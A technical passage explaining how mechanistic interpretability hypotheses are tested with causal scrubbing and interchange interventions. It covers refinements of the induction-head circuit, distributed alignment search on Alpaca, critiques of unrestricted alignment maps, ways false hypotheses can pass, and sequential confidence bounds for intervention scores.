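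### Four refinements

The researchers then looked for information that the naive hypothesis was scrubbing away.

| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| 1: average attention of every first-layer head | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| 2: the last three tokens for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| 3: four first-layer heads left intact for queries and keys | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
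| 4: three of those heads replaced by a simple rule, for queries only | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

**Average attention.** As in the path patching experiments, the naive hypothesis leaves out the transformed copies of the current token that many first-layer heads pass on. These heads produce the copies in much the same way on every text, so an induction head can learn to rely on them as well as on the embedding.

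The first refinement lets the queries and values use what every first-layer head takes from the current token, and lets the keys use what every first-layer head takes from the previous token. The attention weights still come from the partner text, so the induction heads can benefit from a first-layer head's average attention to the current token, but not from how that attention varies with the text. The score for the values rose to 97% and stayed there in all later versions, and the combined score rose from 35% to 62%.

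The second refinement allows the queries and keys to use the current token and the two before it, so the induction heads can match longer sequences, as they also seemed to do in the path patching experiments. Of the sets of positions the researchers tried, this was the smallest that captured nearly all of the effect. The combined score rose to 76%.

The remaining problem was mostly in the queries and keys. Heads 0.2 and 0.5, and to some extent 0.1, often attend to every earlier occurrence of the current token. For example, at the last "Democratic" in one text, head 0.2 attended to all the earlier ones. In the first layer, the input at each position is just the token's embedding, so attending to five copies of "Democratic" gives the same output as attending to one.

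Swapping the attention weights destroys this. In the partner text, the copies are in different places, or there may be none. The head's weight on the current position might average only 0.3 over many texts. The induction heads in the scrubbed model would then receive the transformed copy of "Democratic" at 0.3 of its strength in the intact model, along with material from an unrelated text.

The third refinement leaves these three heads and head 0.0 intact on the way to the queries and keys. This raises the combined score to 91% but makes the hypothesis less informative. It no longer specifies what the four heads attend to, so the tester can't scrub anything about them.

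**Idealised head outputs.** The last refinement restores some of that detail. If heads 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 act as if they attend only to the current token, their output should be close to what they would produce if they actually did. The researchers split each head's output into this idealised version and a remainder, and took the remainder from the partner text. They used the split only for the queries. For the keys, they returned to the second refinement's treatment, scrubbing head 0.0's attention again.

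This version recovered 97% for the queries alone, only one point less than leaving the heads intact. The keys fell back to 91%, and the combined score was 86%. The researchers accepted this as a fairly specific hypothesis that still recovered most of the loss.

In an extra experiment, the researchers tried to describe when head 0.0 doesn't attend to the previous token. In "I've", the tokeniser turns the curly apostrophe into two tokens, and the head skips them and attends from "ve" to "I". It also behaves differently after "a" or "an", and on full stops and the word "to". The researchers used a short list of such cases to sort positions into typical and atypical, and took head 0.0's attention weights only from a text where the same position was of the same type. The combined score rose by another three points. They call this classification clearly somewhat wrong, because it treats a full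 stop and the word after "a" as equivalent although the head handles them differently.

### Parts that pass separately can fail together

The problem is clearest in the second refinement, whose claims about queries, keys and values score 87%, 91% and 97% when tested separately but together leave about a quarter of the induction heads' effect unexplained. A researcher who had tested them only one at a time might have considered the explanation nearly complete.

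The shortfalls in the separate tests are 13, 9 and 3 points, which add up to 25, close to the combined shortfall of 24. The two figures are also close in the other refinements: 41 points against 38 in the first, 8 against 9 in the third, and 15 against 14 in the fourth. The combined shortfall is clearly smaller than the sum only in the naive hypothesis, at 65 points against 80. Perhaps wrong values do little further damage when an induction head already attends to the wrong position.

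Summing the separate shortfalls can't replace the joint test, because the shortfalls may not be additive. But small errors can accumulate quickly. If each of an explanation's ten parts falls short by 3 points, the whole explanation could miss 30% of the effect.

As with path patching, some of the rise in the scores is expected, because each of the first three refinements exempted more of the model from scrubbing. The fourth is more persuasive because it scrubs parts that the third left intact, and the score for the queries hardly changed.

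### What the two-head account leaves out

In 2022, Olsson and colleagues wrote that their group's earlier work had given a "near-complete account" of small attention-only models, and that the two-head induction circuit was perhaps its most interesting finding. The Redwood Research results partly support this circuit, since head 0.0 supplies much of the information the induction heads' keys depend on. But the textbook circuit accounts for only about a third of what the induction heads contribute, even in a two-layer model without MLPs. Buck Shlegeris, one of the developers of causal scrubbing, later wrote that the experiments showed that induction heads "are not the simple circuit which many people claimed".

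*Some common confusion about induction heads*, an essay by a researcher who had spent six months at Redwood Research, takes a more moderate view. It argues that the two-head circuit is probably the best short description, because if a researcher could keep only one path each for the queries, keys and values, the circuit's paths would recover the most loss. The essay leaves open whether the description is mostly true with some details missing, or covers only a small part of what the heads do. A score of 35% doesn't settle this, because the later paths were added without an explanation of what they do.

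The essay also separates two meanings of "induction head". One is the two-head mechanism in small models. The other is a behaviour: on repeated sequences of random tokens, the head attends to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence and raises that token's logit. Researchers can measure the behaviour in a model of any size, but it doesn't reveal the mechanism. In GPT-2 small, for example, two of the IOI circuit's Name Movers and two of its induction heads score in the top 10% of heads on both parts of the behavioural test, although the two types of head have quite different roles in the circuit.

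In another small model, induction also involved more than one head feeding another. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, trained two-layer attention-only transformers on an artificial task. Each input had two images with arbitrary labels, then a third image of the same kind as one of them, and the model had to give the matching label. Several second-layer heads learned to find and copy the right label. The model was about 98% accurate when the strongest of these was the only second-layer head left on, and also when it was the only one turned off.

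Singh and colleagues found three previous-token heads in the first layer, and found no one-to-one pairing between them and the induction heads. Each of the three was enough on its own to bring at least one of the strongest induction heads above chance. The values also passed partly through first-layer heads, which is consistent with the gain Redwood Research saw after letting values depend on more than the embedding. The models were trained only on this task, so we can't tell from them how common such wiring is in language models.

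Induction heads in larger models show some of the same complications. Saanum (2025) studied induction heads in the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B, using prompts where a repeated token had been followed by different tokens. The standard account doesn't specify which of these successors an induction head should attend to. Some heads attended more to the most recent one and others to the first. Some also used the tokens before the match, much as the heads in Redwood Research's two-layer model did.

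## Testing predicted changes with interchange interventions

Every swap in causal scrubbing should leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Interchange interventions can also use swaps that should change the output, to test whether the new output is the one the hypothesis predicts. The tester runs the network on one input, the base, but sets an activation to its value on another input, the source. The tester then makes the corresponding change in a simple algorithm that is supposed to describe the network, and compares the two outputs.

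### One swap by hand

Stanford AI Lab explains the method with a small network that adds three numbers, a, b and c. The hypothesis is that the network computes (a + b) + c and that one hidden neuron, L3, holds a + b.

Take the base (1, 3, 5), which adds up to 9, and the source (4, 5, 6), which adds up to 15. In the algorithm, a + b is 4 on the base and 9 on the source. Replacing the 4 with the 9 gives 9 + 5 = 14, which isn't the correct sum for either input. The tester now runs the network on the base with L3 set to its value on the source. An output of 14 supports the hypothesis, and other outputs would point to other mechanisms:

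| Network's output after the swap | What L3 may hold |
|---|---|
| 9 | Nothing that affects the output |
| 11 | Only b |
| 12 | Only a |
| 14 | a + b |
| 15 | The whole sum |

A single match could be a coincidence, so the tester repeats this for many pairs of inputs. Some sources don't change the predicted output. With (2, 2, 7), for example, a + b is again 4, so the output should stay at 9. Causal scrubbing would allow only swaps of this kind.

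### Causal abstraction and interchange intervention accuracy

The theory behind the test is causal abstraction. Its high-level model is the algorithm, written as a graph of variables, and its low-level model is the network. An alignment pairs each variable with a set of activations and a function τ that converts those activations into the variable's value. As Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, define it, an algorithm $A$ is an abstraction of a network $N$ if, for every input $x$ and every intervention $i$ on the network,

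$$\tau\big(N_i(x)\big) = A_{\tau(i)}\big(\tau(x)\big)$$

In other words, changing the network and then translating the result into the algorithm's variables gives the same values as translating first and then changing the algorithm.

Checking this in full would require τ for every intermediate variable, which researchers rarely know. Interchange interventions avoid the problem, because the same source input supplies the new value on both sides and the tester compares only the final outputs. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the proportion of swaps for which the outputs agree. For one variable $v$ and its aligned activation $z$,

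$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|X|^2} \sum_{b,\,s \,\in\, X} \mathbf{1}\big[N(b;\, z \leftarrow z(s)) = A(b;\, v \leftarrow v(s))\big]$$

where $b$ is the base, $s$ is the source and $X$ is the set of inputs.

A network can be right on every input and still have an imperfect IIA. Geiger and colleagues give an example with two inputs, $p$ and $q$, each 0 or 1, and two hidden neurons:

$$h_1 = 0.94p - 0.34q, \qquad h_2 = 0.34p + 0.94q$$

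The network outputs "true" if $h_1 + h_2$ is above 1.8, which happens only when both inputs are 1. Suppose we hypothesize that $h_1$ holds $p$ and $h_2$ holds $q$. With the base (0, 1) and the source (1, 1), replacing the base's $p$ with the source's changes the algorithm's answer to "true". In the network, the corresponding swap changes $h_1$ to 0.60 and leaves $h_2$ at 0.94, so the total is 1.54 and the output is still "false".

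For swaps of $p$, this is the only mismatch among the 16 pairs of base and source, so the IIA is 15/16, or 94%. But if $h_1$ had no effect, the network would always give its original answer, and 12 of the 16 pairs would still match. An IIA of 75% would therefore be no evidence for the hypothesis.

### Where the test disagrees with causal scrubbing

| | Causal scrubbing | Interchange interventions |
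|---|---|---|
| Swaps | Only those that preserve the claimed features | Any, including those that change a variable |
| Prediction | Performance survives | The output matches the algorithm's new output |
| Role of the algorithm | Sorts inputs into interchangeable groups | Computes the expected output |
| Score | Average loss | Proportion of matching outputs |
| Graph | Treeified | Usually the network's own |

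Some hypotheses pass causal scrubbing but fail interchange interventions. Suppose every node in a hypothesis stores all the information it receives. Two inputs then match only if they are identical, so causal scrubbing changes nothing and the hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss. The hypothesis fails interchange interventions because an algorithm that only stores its input never produces an answer to compare with the network's. Interchange interventions are also stricter about errors that cancel out, because they check each swap separately instead of averaging the loss.

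Early versions of the interchange test changed only one variable at a time, so some false hypotheses passed. Suppose a network has five copies of a component that checks whether a number is between 5 and 10, and answers by majority vote. A false hypothesis is that two copies check only for "at least 5", two check only for "at most 10", and one checks for both, with the answer "yes" if at least four checks pass. Replacing any one copy never changes the answer of either the network or the hypothesized algorithm, so this hypothesis has an IIA of 100%.

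Swapping two activations at once reveals the error. Let the base be 7, and let both "at least 5" copies take their activations from the source 1. Three of the five checks still pass, so the network answers "yes", but the algorithm answers "no". Causal scrubbing also rejects the hypothesis, because it can replace an "at least 5" copy's activation on 7 with its activation on 18. If the dataset is 1, 7 and 18, the scrubbed network gets 7 right in only 11 of 16 equally likely runs. Later versions of the interchange test allow several swaps at once.

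Treeification can still make causal scrubbing stricter. Suppose B reads the input, C reads the input and B, and D reads B and C. Without treeification, once the tester has set both B and C, the base input no longer affects D, so D combines at most two inputs. In the treeified model, C has its own copy of B, which can run on a third input. A hypothesis may pass every ordinary interchange intervention but fail on such a combination.

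Both tests compare only outputs, so a hypothesis can pass either one even if it includes steps the network doesn't perform. If a network always answers "true", then any algorithm that always answers "true" passes, however elaborate its intermediate variables. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) says that a perfect IIA for all variables shows that every possible intervention has the same effect in the algorithm and the network. That holds for effects on the output, but the full definition of causal abstraction also requires the intermediate values to match.

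### Learning where a variable is

The two-neuron network failed because the hypothesis assigned each variable to a single neuron. Rotating $(h_1, h_2)$ by −20° recovers $(p, q)$ exactly. With the base (0, 1) and the source (1, 1), the tester can rotate both activations, replace the base's first coordinate with the source's, and rotate the result back. The network then receives (0.60, 1.28) and outputs "true", as predicted. This alignment gives an IIA of 100%.

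Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in the same paper, learns the rotation. If $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the activations on the base and the source, the network continues from

$$h' = R^{-1}\big((1-m) \circ R h_b + m \circ R h_s\big)$$

where $R$ is the rotation, $\circ$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate, and $m$ is 1 for the coordinates assigned to the variable and 0 for the rest. Gradient descent adjusts $R$ until the network's outputs after swaps match the algorithm's as closely as possible. The network and the algorithm stay fixed. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS as activation patching in a transformed basis, with some coordinates left over for activity that doesn't affect the behaviour.

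Geiger and colleagues first tried distributed alignment search (DAS) on a network that receives four objects and decides whether (w = x) = (y = z). The natural algorithm computes the two inner equalities and then compares them. In the first layer of a network with 16 neurons per layer, DAS reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100% for this algorithm, while a search over groups of individual neurons reached only 60%. These figures are for training data, and each DAS figure is the best of three runs. By the third layer, the IIA had fallen to 50%, which is chance.

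They also fine-tuned BERT, an earlier language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by one word, as "in a car" follows from "in a taxi". DAS found a perfect alignment with an algorithm that has one variable for whether the first word entails the second and another for negation. But Geiger and colleagues also found a representation of a single word inside the directions aligned with the entailment variable, with an IIA of up to 98%. They concluded that these directions stored the identities of the two words rather than the relation between them. Swapping both words also swaps their relation, so the original result fits either explanation. The same check on the equality network gave an IIA of about 50%, which suggests that the network did compute equality.

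### Price tagging in Alpaca

DAS requires the researcher to choose how many coordinates a variable gets. In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which learns this number along with the rotation. They used it on Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter language model trained to follow instructions. They told the model to say yes only if an item "costs between [X.XX] and [X.XX] dollars" and no otherwise, then gave it an amount.

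Wu and colleagues tested four algorithms that all solve the task perfectly but imply different results for swaps. Suppose the base has a range of 2.00 to 6.00 and an amount of 1.50, so the answer is "no". The source has a range of 3.00 to 7.00 and an amount of 4.00.

- If the swapped variable is "the amount is above the lower bound", it changes from false to true. The amount is also below the base's upper bound, so the answer should become "yes".
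- If the swapped variable is the midpoint of the range, it changes from 4.00 to 5.00. The amount is now 3.50 away from the midpoint, still more than half the width of the base's range, so the answer should stay "no".

Wu and colleagues trained a separate alignment for each algorithm at seven layers and a series of token positions. Alpaca's 85% accuracy on the task is a rough upper limit on the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), because the algorithms never make the mistakes that Alpaca does.

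| Variables in the algorithm | Highest IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the amount is above the lower bound | 90% | about 50% |
| The same, and whether it is below the upper bound | 86% | about 50% |
| The midpoint of the range | 70% | about 60% |
| The range itself | 72% | about 60% |

The two algorithms that compare the amount with the bounds clearly fit better than the others. The gap between 90% and 86% is not evidence for the one-variable version, because the two-variable version involves more claims and is harder to align. Each variable took up only 5–10% of the representation. The alignments suggest that the comparisons are complete around the tenth layer, a little before the end of the prompt, and that Alpaca later copies the results to the last token.

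A learned rotation might fit only the training prompts, so Wu and colleagues also tested it on others. An alignment trained on the range 5.49 to 8.49 had an IIA of 94% there and 95% on the range 2.51 to 5.51. The IIA was 83% both when irrelevant text preceded the instruction and when the model had to answer "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No". On 1,000 prompts that Alpaca got wrong, the IIA was still 71%, so the model may make the same comparisons on those prompts and go wrong afterwards.

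They then ran Boundless DAS on a network with the same architecture but random weights. The IIA reached 69% at some positions, about the same as always giving the most common answer (66%), but fell to 0% on all the checks with changed prompts. These checks are better evidence for the alignments in Alpaca than the high scores alone.

A low score is harder to interpret because, as Wu and colleagues note, the network may encode a variable in a way that no rotation can isolate, or may use an algorithm that nobody proposed. Stanford NLP Group's *Scaling interpretability with LLMs* (2023) adds that the method can't yet search over several tokens together because the rotation matrix becomes too large.

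### The objection from unrestricted maps

A rotation is a restrictive kind of alignment map, and nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires it. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without such a restriction, any algorithm that solves a task can be a perfect match for any network that solves it, under these assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as texts can.
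- Every layer keeps all the information about the input.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order.

The adding network shows roughly why. To pass the test with the base (1, 3, 5) and the source (4, 5, 6), the map only has to turn that combination of base and source into some activation that makes the network output 14, and by assumption one exists. Since every input has its own activation, an unrestricted map can treat each combination separately, like a lookup table. The network then passes even if it never computes a + b.

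Sutter and colleagues also tested whether training could find such maps. They compared rotations with small invertible neural networks, which can bend the space of activations as well as rotate it. On the equality task, rotations reproduced the earlier result, with a much lower IIA in the third layer. The flexible maps gave a nearly perfect IIA in every layer, so the apparent loss of the variable depended on the choice of map. In an untrained network, the most flexible map reached an IIA of over 80%.

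They repeated the experiment on IOI with Pythia models of 31 to 410 million parameters. Their algorithm has one variable, which records whether the repeated name is the first or second of the two names introduced. Only the 160- and 410-million-parameter models learned the task, but flexible maps achieved perfect IIA for untrained models of every size. This goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task. In the largest model, accuracy began to improve only around training step 3,000, whereas IIA with the most flexible map was nearly perfect throughout.

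Flexible maps didn't always succeed. For an equality algorithm whose only variable is the identity of the first object, the IIA stayed near 50%, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to a map that was still too simple. When they trained an IOI map on one set of names and tested it on another, the IIA was low, as one would expect if the map had memorised names. The untrained network failed in a similar way in the Alpaca experiments.

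The usual reply is to restrict the maps to linear ones such as rotations. In the largest Pythia model, the IIA with a linear map rose during training along with the model's accuracy, as it should if the test measures something the model has learned. Sutter and colleagues find this intuitively persuasive but say they can't justify it formally. The IIA with a linear map was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so even a linear map may partly learn the task itself. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is independent reason to think the network encodes the variable linearly. Otherwise, a researcher has to trade the map's accuracy against its complexity, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to do so.

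The restriction is therefore part of the hypothesis, because without it the claim that a layer holds a + b "in some form" is true of any layer that preserves the input. An experiment can refute the more specific claim that the layer holds a + b along one direction. Reporting the kind of map, the IIA on new kinds of input and the IIA for an untrained network would let readers judge how much of the score comes from the map.

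### What causal abstraction claims to unify

In *Causal Abstraction* (2025), Geiger and colleagues claim that the theory provides a common language for most mechanistic interpretability methods. Their list includes activation patching, path patching, causal mediation analysis, causal scrubbing, circuit analysis and DAS. It also includes sparse autoencoders, which search for features without a proposed algorithm, and steering, which changes activations to control a model's behaviour. They describe path patching as a series of interchange interventions in which the result of one swap supplies the value for the next.

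They also extend the theory to variables spread over overlapping sets of neurons, and formally define graded faithfulness and the idea that networks encode features linearly. A common language makes it easier to state how two tests differ, but the disagreements with causal scrubbing show that it doesn't make them equivalent. It also doesn't settle which maps to allow, since the general definition permits any one-to-one translation of the activations.

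## Reading the score and catching false hypotheses that pass

In the two-neuron example, an interchange intervention accuracy of 75% was no evidence for the hypothesis, because a neuron with no effect would have scored the same. Loss recovered also needs to be compared with a baseline, since a classifier that ignores the string recovers 87% of the loss in the parentheses experiments.

### What the percentage measures

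About 26% of the test strings are balanced. The best that a classifier can do without looking at the string is to give every string a 26% chance of being balanced. Its average loss is then

$$-(0.26 \ln 0.26 + 0.74 \ln 0.74) = 0.573$$

If a loss of 4.30 (shuffled labels) scores 0% and a loss of 0.0003 (the intact model) scores 100%, then the constant guess, with a loss of 0.573, scores 87%. The full hypothesis in experiment 4 does worse, with a loss of 1.22 and a score of 72%. Experiments 3a and 3b also do worse than the constant guess, and 2a and 2b beat it only narrowly.

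One of the researchers pointed this out after publication and said the original results should have included the comparison, but still considered the explanation meaningful. The intact model is extremely confident, and the scrubbed model stays confident even when the swaps make its answer wrong. The researcher expected that rescaling the scrubbed model's outputs to fit the labels would bring its loss well below that of the constant guess.

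The accuracy figures support this. In experiment 4 the scrubbed model classified 82% of strings correctly, while a classifier that always answers "unbalanced" gets 74%. If the correct answers added almost nothing to the loss, the wrong 18% had an average loss of about 1.22 / 0.18 = 6.8, which means that the model typically gave the right label a probability of around 0.1%. Suppose a tester keeps all the model's answers but sets its confidence in each of them to 82%. The loss falls to

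$$-(0.82 \ln 0.82 + 0.18 \ln 0.18) = 0.47$$

This is better than the constant guess, so the scrubbed model does retain some information about the strings. But the score now depends heavily on the choice of zero:

| Loss that counts as 0% | Loss in experiment 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 4.30 (shuffled labels) | 1.22 | 72% |
| 0.573 (constant guess) | 1.22 | −113% |
| 0.573 (constant guess) | 0.47 (confidence set to 82%) | 18% |

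A finer correction could raise the last figure. None of the three figures measures how much of the mechanism the researchers understand, because the scale doesn't count components or steps. The 72% can be compared with the 88% of experiment 2b, which has the same zero, but not with the 86% for induction, where 0% is set by a model with two scrubbed heads. The same caution applies to general figures, such as the statement by Barez and colleagues that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of "behavioural variance". Buck Shlegeris, who helped to develop the method, later wrote that he was "pretty confused" about how to interpret its numbers.

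In the discussion under *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, one of the developers suggests treating an unchanged loss as a prediction of the hypothesis. A failed prediction counts against the hypothesis, but a successful one doesn't prove it, because false hypotheses can make true predictions.

### How a false hypothesis passes

A hypothesis can use a feature that nearly matches the true one, as the equal-count test did in experiment 1a. Suppose a network's answer depends on a yes-or-no feature, and the hypothesis uses another that differs from it on 2% of inputs. A swap goes wrong only if exactly one of the two inputs is among that 2%, which happens in about 4% of swaps (2 × 0.02 × 0.98). If shuffled labels give a 50% error rate, the false hypothesis scores 92%. A correct hypothesis that omits a minor component could easily score the same.

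A hypothesis can also omit a component that normally suppresses the behaviour. Redwood Research gives the Negative Name Mover Heads in the IOI circuit as an example. A model may rely on a heuristic that is only sometimes right and have other components that weaken the heuristic's effect. On prompts where the heuristic works, those components only lower the model's performance, so scrubbing them improves it.

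Suppose one head adds 3 to the logit difference on such prompts, a suppressing head subtracts 1, and another useful head adds 1, for a total of 3. If the hypothesis includes only the first head, the tester replaces the other two heads' activations with ones from unrelated prompts, which carry no information about the names in the original prompt and contribute roughly 0. The total is still about 3, so the hypothesis scores close to 100% although it leaves out two of the three heads that matter.

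Scrubbing can also lower a model's loss by cancelling some of its errors. Suppose two activations always carry the same error, either +1 or −1, so that their sum is off by 2 and the squared error is 4. Under the false hypothesis that these errors are unrelated, the tester may draw the two activations from different inputs. The errors then cancel half the time, and the average squared error falls to 2.

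Redwood Research encountered this in two variants of experiment 3a on the parenthesis checker. In 3a, the tester draws one string for each position to supply head 2.1's whole input there. That input is a sum of five terms: the embedding and the outputs of the first two attention layers and the first two MLPs. Experiment 3d adds the claim that only the first attention layer and the two MLPs matter, so one string supplies those three terms and a random string supplies the other two. Experiment 3c goes further and draws a separate string for each of the three.

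| Experiment | Strings per position | Loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3a | 1 | 0.97 | 77% |
| 3d | 2 | 0.81 | 81% |
| 3c | 4 | 0.69 | 84% |

The loss fell at each step, even though each hypothesis was more specific than the last. The researchers attribute this to the signs of imbalance that some permitted strings carry. When one string supplies the whole input, those signs reach head 2.1 together. When four strings supply it, the sign in one term is often masked by the other three.

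In the earlier illustration, 5% of the activations carried such a sign, and the chance of at least one false alarm over 40 positions was 87%. Suppose instead that each sign is spread evenly over four parts of the input, and that head 2.1 reacts only if at least three parts carry it. When the four parts come from four separate strings, the head reacts at about 0.05% of positions, and the chance of at least one false alarm drops to 2%.

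The researchers don't accept the higher scores as legitimate. If the hypothesis in 3c is true, using the same string for all four parts is as valid as drawing four strings separately. Experiment 3a used the same string and scored 77%.

### Errors that cancel in the average

Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues systematically studied false hypotheses that pass in March 2023. They built small computational graphs by hand, so they knew which hypotheses were false. One graph added four digits in a fixed order, and they scrubbed it under all 24 hypotheses about the order. The correct order had a squared error of 0, compared with 68.2 for shuffled labels, and the error rose with the number of additions that a hypothesis got wrong. Swapping the first two digits made no difference, as expected, because their sum is the same in either order.

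They then found false hypotheses that passed. In one example, the correct answer is the sum of a list whose last element is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The graph always outputs this sum plus 2, so its mean absolute error is 2. The false hypothesis says that the last element doesn't matter, so the tester can replace it with the last element of another list.

| Last element | Replacement | Share of runs | Error after scrubbing |
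|---|---|---|---|
| Same as replacement | Same | 50% | 2 |
| +1 | −1 | 25% | 0 |
| −1 | +1 | 25% | 4 |

The average is still 2, so the hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss, although shuffled labels give an error of 6. Using squared error instead of absolute error would reveal the problem, because the loss would rise from 4 to 6. Comparing the losses one input at a time would also reveal it, because they rise or fall by 1 on average.

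In Scheurer and colleagues' other example, the label is 1 if exactly one of two bits is 1. The graph returns the first bit and is right half the time. The false hypothesis that it returns the second bit also gives an error of about 0.5. But shuffled labels give 0.5 too, so 0% and 100% are at the same point and the percentage is meaningless. They note that cancellation is more likely when a model performs poorly, because a swap has more wrong answers to correct. They recommend looking at the loss on individual inputs. They don't claim to know how often such cases arise in trained networks.

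One of the developers of causal scrubbing objected to the advice to compare individual inputs, raising the problem of noise again and adding that understanding the noise wouldn't help anyone predict whether the mechanism will work on new data. Another participant answered that a heuristic with no net effect on one dataset may help or harm the model a great deal on another, so an explanation that omits it could lead to a false prediction. The second argument seems stronger if the purpose is to predict behaviour on new inputs, since nobody can tell in advance which of the ignored differences are noise. A tester can report both measures, and comparing individual inputs requires no extra swaps.

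### A hypothesis that supplies the missing answers

The developers of causal scrubbing constructed a more extreme example of a false hypothesis that passes. A model receives a number and a game mode, which is equally likely to be EASY or HARD. It can either guess the last bit of the number's hash, a value that is computed from the number but looks random, or answer "I don't know".

| Mode | Correct guess | Wrong guess | "I don't know" |
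|---|---|---|---|
| EASY | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| HARD | 10 | −20 | 0 |

Suppose the model can't compute hashes. A blind guess then scores an average of (2 − 1) / 2 = 0.5 points in EASY mode and (10 − 20) / 2 = −5 in HARD mode. The best strategy is to guess in EASY mode and answer "I don't know" in HARD mode, which averages (0.5 + 0) / 2 = 0.25 points.

Suppose a tester checks the false hypothesis that the model outputs its guess in EASY mode and the correct answer in HARD mode. The tester can replace any input with another for which the hypothesis predicts the same output. For a HARD input whose correct answer is 1, half of the permitted replacements are other HARD inputs with the answer 1. The model outputs "I don't know" on these and scores 0. The other half are EASY inputs on which the model's guess is 1. The tester scores this guess against the HARD input's answer, which is also 1, so the model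 scores 10. The average score for HARD inputs is therefore 5.

For an EASY input, half of the replacements are HARD inputs, which give "I don't know" and 0 points. The others are EASY inputs with the same guess, which is right half the time and worth 0.5 points on average. The average for EASY inputs is therefore 0.25, and the overall score is

$$\frac{5 + 0.25}{2} = 2.625$$

The scrubbed model scores more than ten times as high as the real one, under the hypothesis that the model has an ability it lacks. The correct answers come from the rule for choosing replacements, which uses the true hash. A score this high would make most testers suspicious. But if the hypothesis also left out something useful, the omission could offset the false gain and make the score plausible.

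### Letting an adversary add detail

In each of these cases, the hypothesis leaves out some relationship that would have lowered the score if included. Redwood Research therefore proposes having an adversary try to change the score by making the hypothesis more specific. If the hypothesis already includes everything that matters, extra detail should have little effect.

The adversary combines two hypotheses by taking their *join*, which permits a swap only if both hypotheses permit it. Equivalently, once the two interpretations have the same shape, each node of the joined interpretation holds a pair of values, one from each hypothesis, and two inputs match only if both values agree.

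In the hash example, the adversary can add the claim that the game mode matters. Once this claim is joined to the original hypothesis, the tester can replace HARD inputs only with other HARD inputs, which produce the answer "I don't know" and score 0 points. The tester can replace EASY inputs only with EASY inputs that lead to the same guess, and these average 0.5 points. The score falls from 2.625 to 0.25, which exposes the original hypothesis as false. In the example with the suppressing head, adding that head lowers the logit difference from 3 to 2. In experiment 3c, the adversary asks for all the parts to come from one string.

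A related test uses the permitted swaps that make the hypothesis look worst. The developer who suggested it in the discussion of *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* thought it was equivalent to an adversarial join. Another participant disagreed, because the tester could also replace every interchangeable activation with the single most damaging one, which an adversarial join would not do. One of Scheurer's co-authors expected a worst-case test to catch their cancellation examples but to give less information about how wrong a hypothesis is. A score based on the worst swap can't distinguish a hypothesis with one rare flaw from one that is wrong throughout.

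The developers first hoped for something like the software that checks mathematical proofs, which accepts a proof only if every step is valid. They now doubt that an efficient checker could reject all false explanations, and suspect that the problem is NP-hard (in a class with no known fast solution). They call explanations of networks defeasible, meaning that a further argument can always overturn them.

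Several problems remained open when they published the proposal in 2022:

- The adversary may want to rewrite the model into an equal graph that doesn't fit the one in the original hypothesis. The developers didn't know how to join hypotheses about incompatible graphs. They call this a "pretty bad problem", since such rewrites are so useful in practice. The Alignment Research Center, a research organisation, had worked on a very similar problem for some time without solving it.
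- An adversary only adds detail, so a vague hypothesis can survive. One idea was to give each hypothesis a budget for how far it could restrict the random swaps.
- The process might produce explanations that no person could understand.

Even without a full solution, a tester can use the adversary's approach by hand, for instance by restoring one omitted component at a time. Finding no damaging detail is stronger evidence for the hypothesis if the search had a good chance of finding one.

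### Error bounds on an intervention score

Every score is also an estimate from a limited number of runs. An ordinary confidence interval assumes that the tester fixed this number in advance. If the tester checks the results as they come in and stops when they look good, the interval is no longer valid. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, July 2026) presents a method that allows for repeated checks.

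The tester first states what the score is an average of:

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mathcal{D},\; I \sim \Pi}\left[Y(X, I)\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of inputs, $\Pi$ is the distribution of interventions, and $Y$ is the score of a single test, between 0 and 1. For a fixed number of tests $n$, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives the margin of error. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the average of the tests is within

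$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the true value. For 95% confidence, $\delta$ is 0.05, and 2,000 tests give a margin of 0.030. To let the tester stop at any point, Asiaee replaces $\delta$ with $6\delta/(\pi^2 n^2)$ at each $n$. These smaller allowances add up to $\delta$ over all values of $n$, so the chance that the interval is ever wrong is at most 5%. At 2,000 tests, the margin grows to 0.070.

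A sharper version tests each candidate value of θ by betting against it. If the candidate is 0.90, a gambler bets that the true score is higher. After each test with score $B$, the gambler's money is multiplied by $1 + \lambda(B - 0.90)$, where $\lambda$ is the size of the bet. If the true score is 0.90, the game is fair, and the chance of ever reaching 20 times the starting amount is at most 1 in 20. Reaching that amount therefore rules out 0.90 with 95% confidence. If every test scores 1 and $\lambda$ is 0.5, the largest bet that Asiaee allows, the money grows by 5% per test and reaches 20 times the starting amount after 62 tests. In Asiaee's experiments, the betting version needed 64 tests to establish that a perfect explanation scores at least 0.90, while the Hoeffding version needed 889.

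Asiaee applied both versions to IOI in GPT-2 small. The tests restored between 3 and 13 heads on corrupted prompts and measured how much of the clean logit difference returned. Average recovery was between 0.959 and 0.972 for every set. After 2,000 tests, the betting margin was about 0.005. Even for the three Name Movers alone, 110 tests were enough to establish a recovery of at least 0.90.

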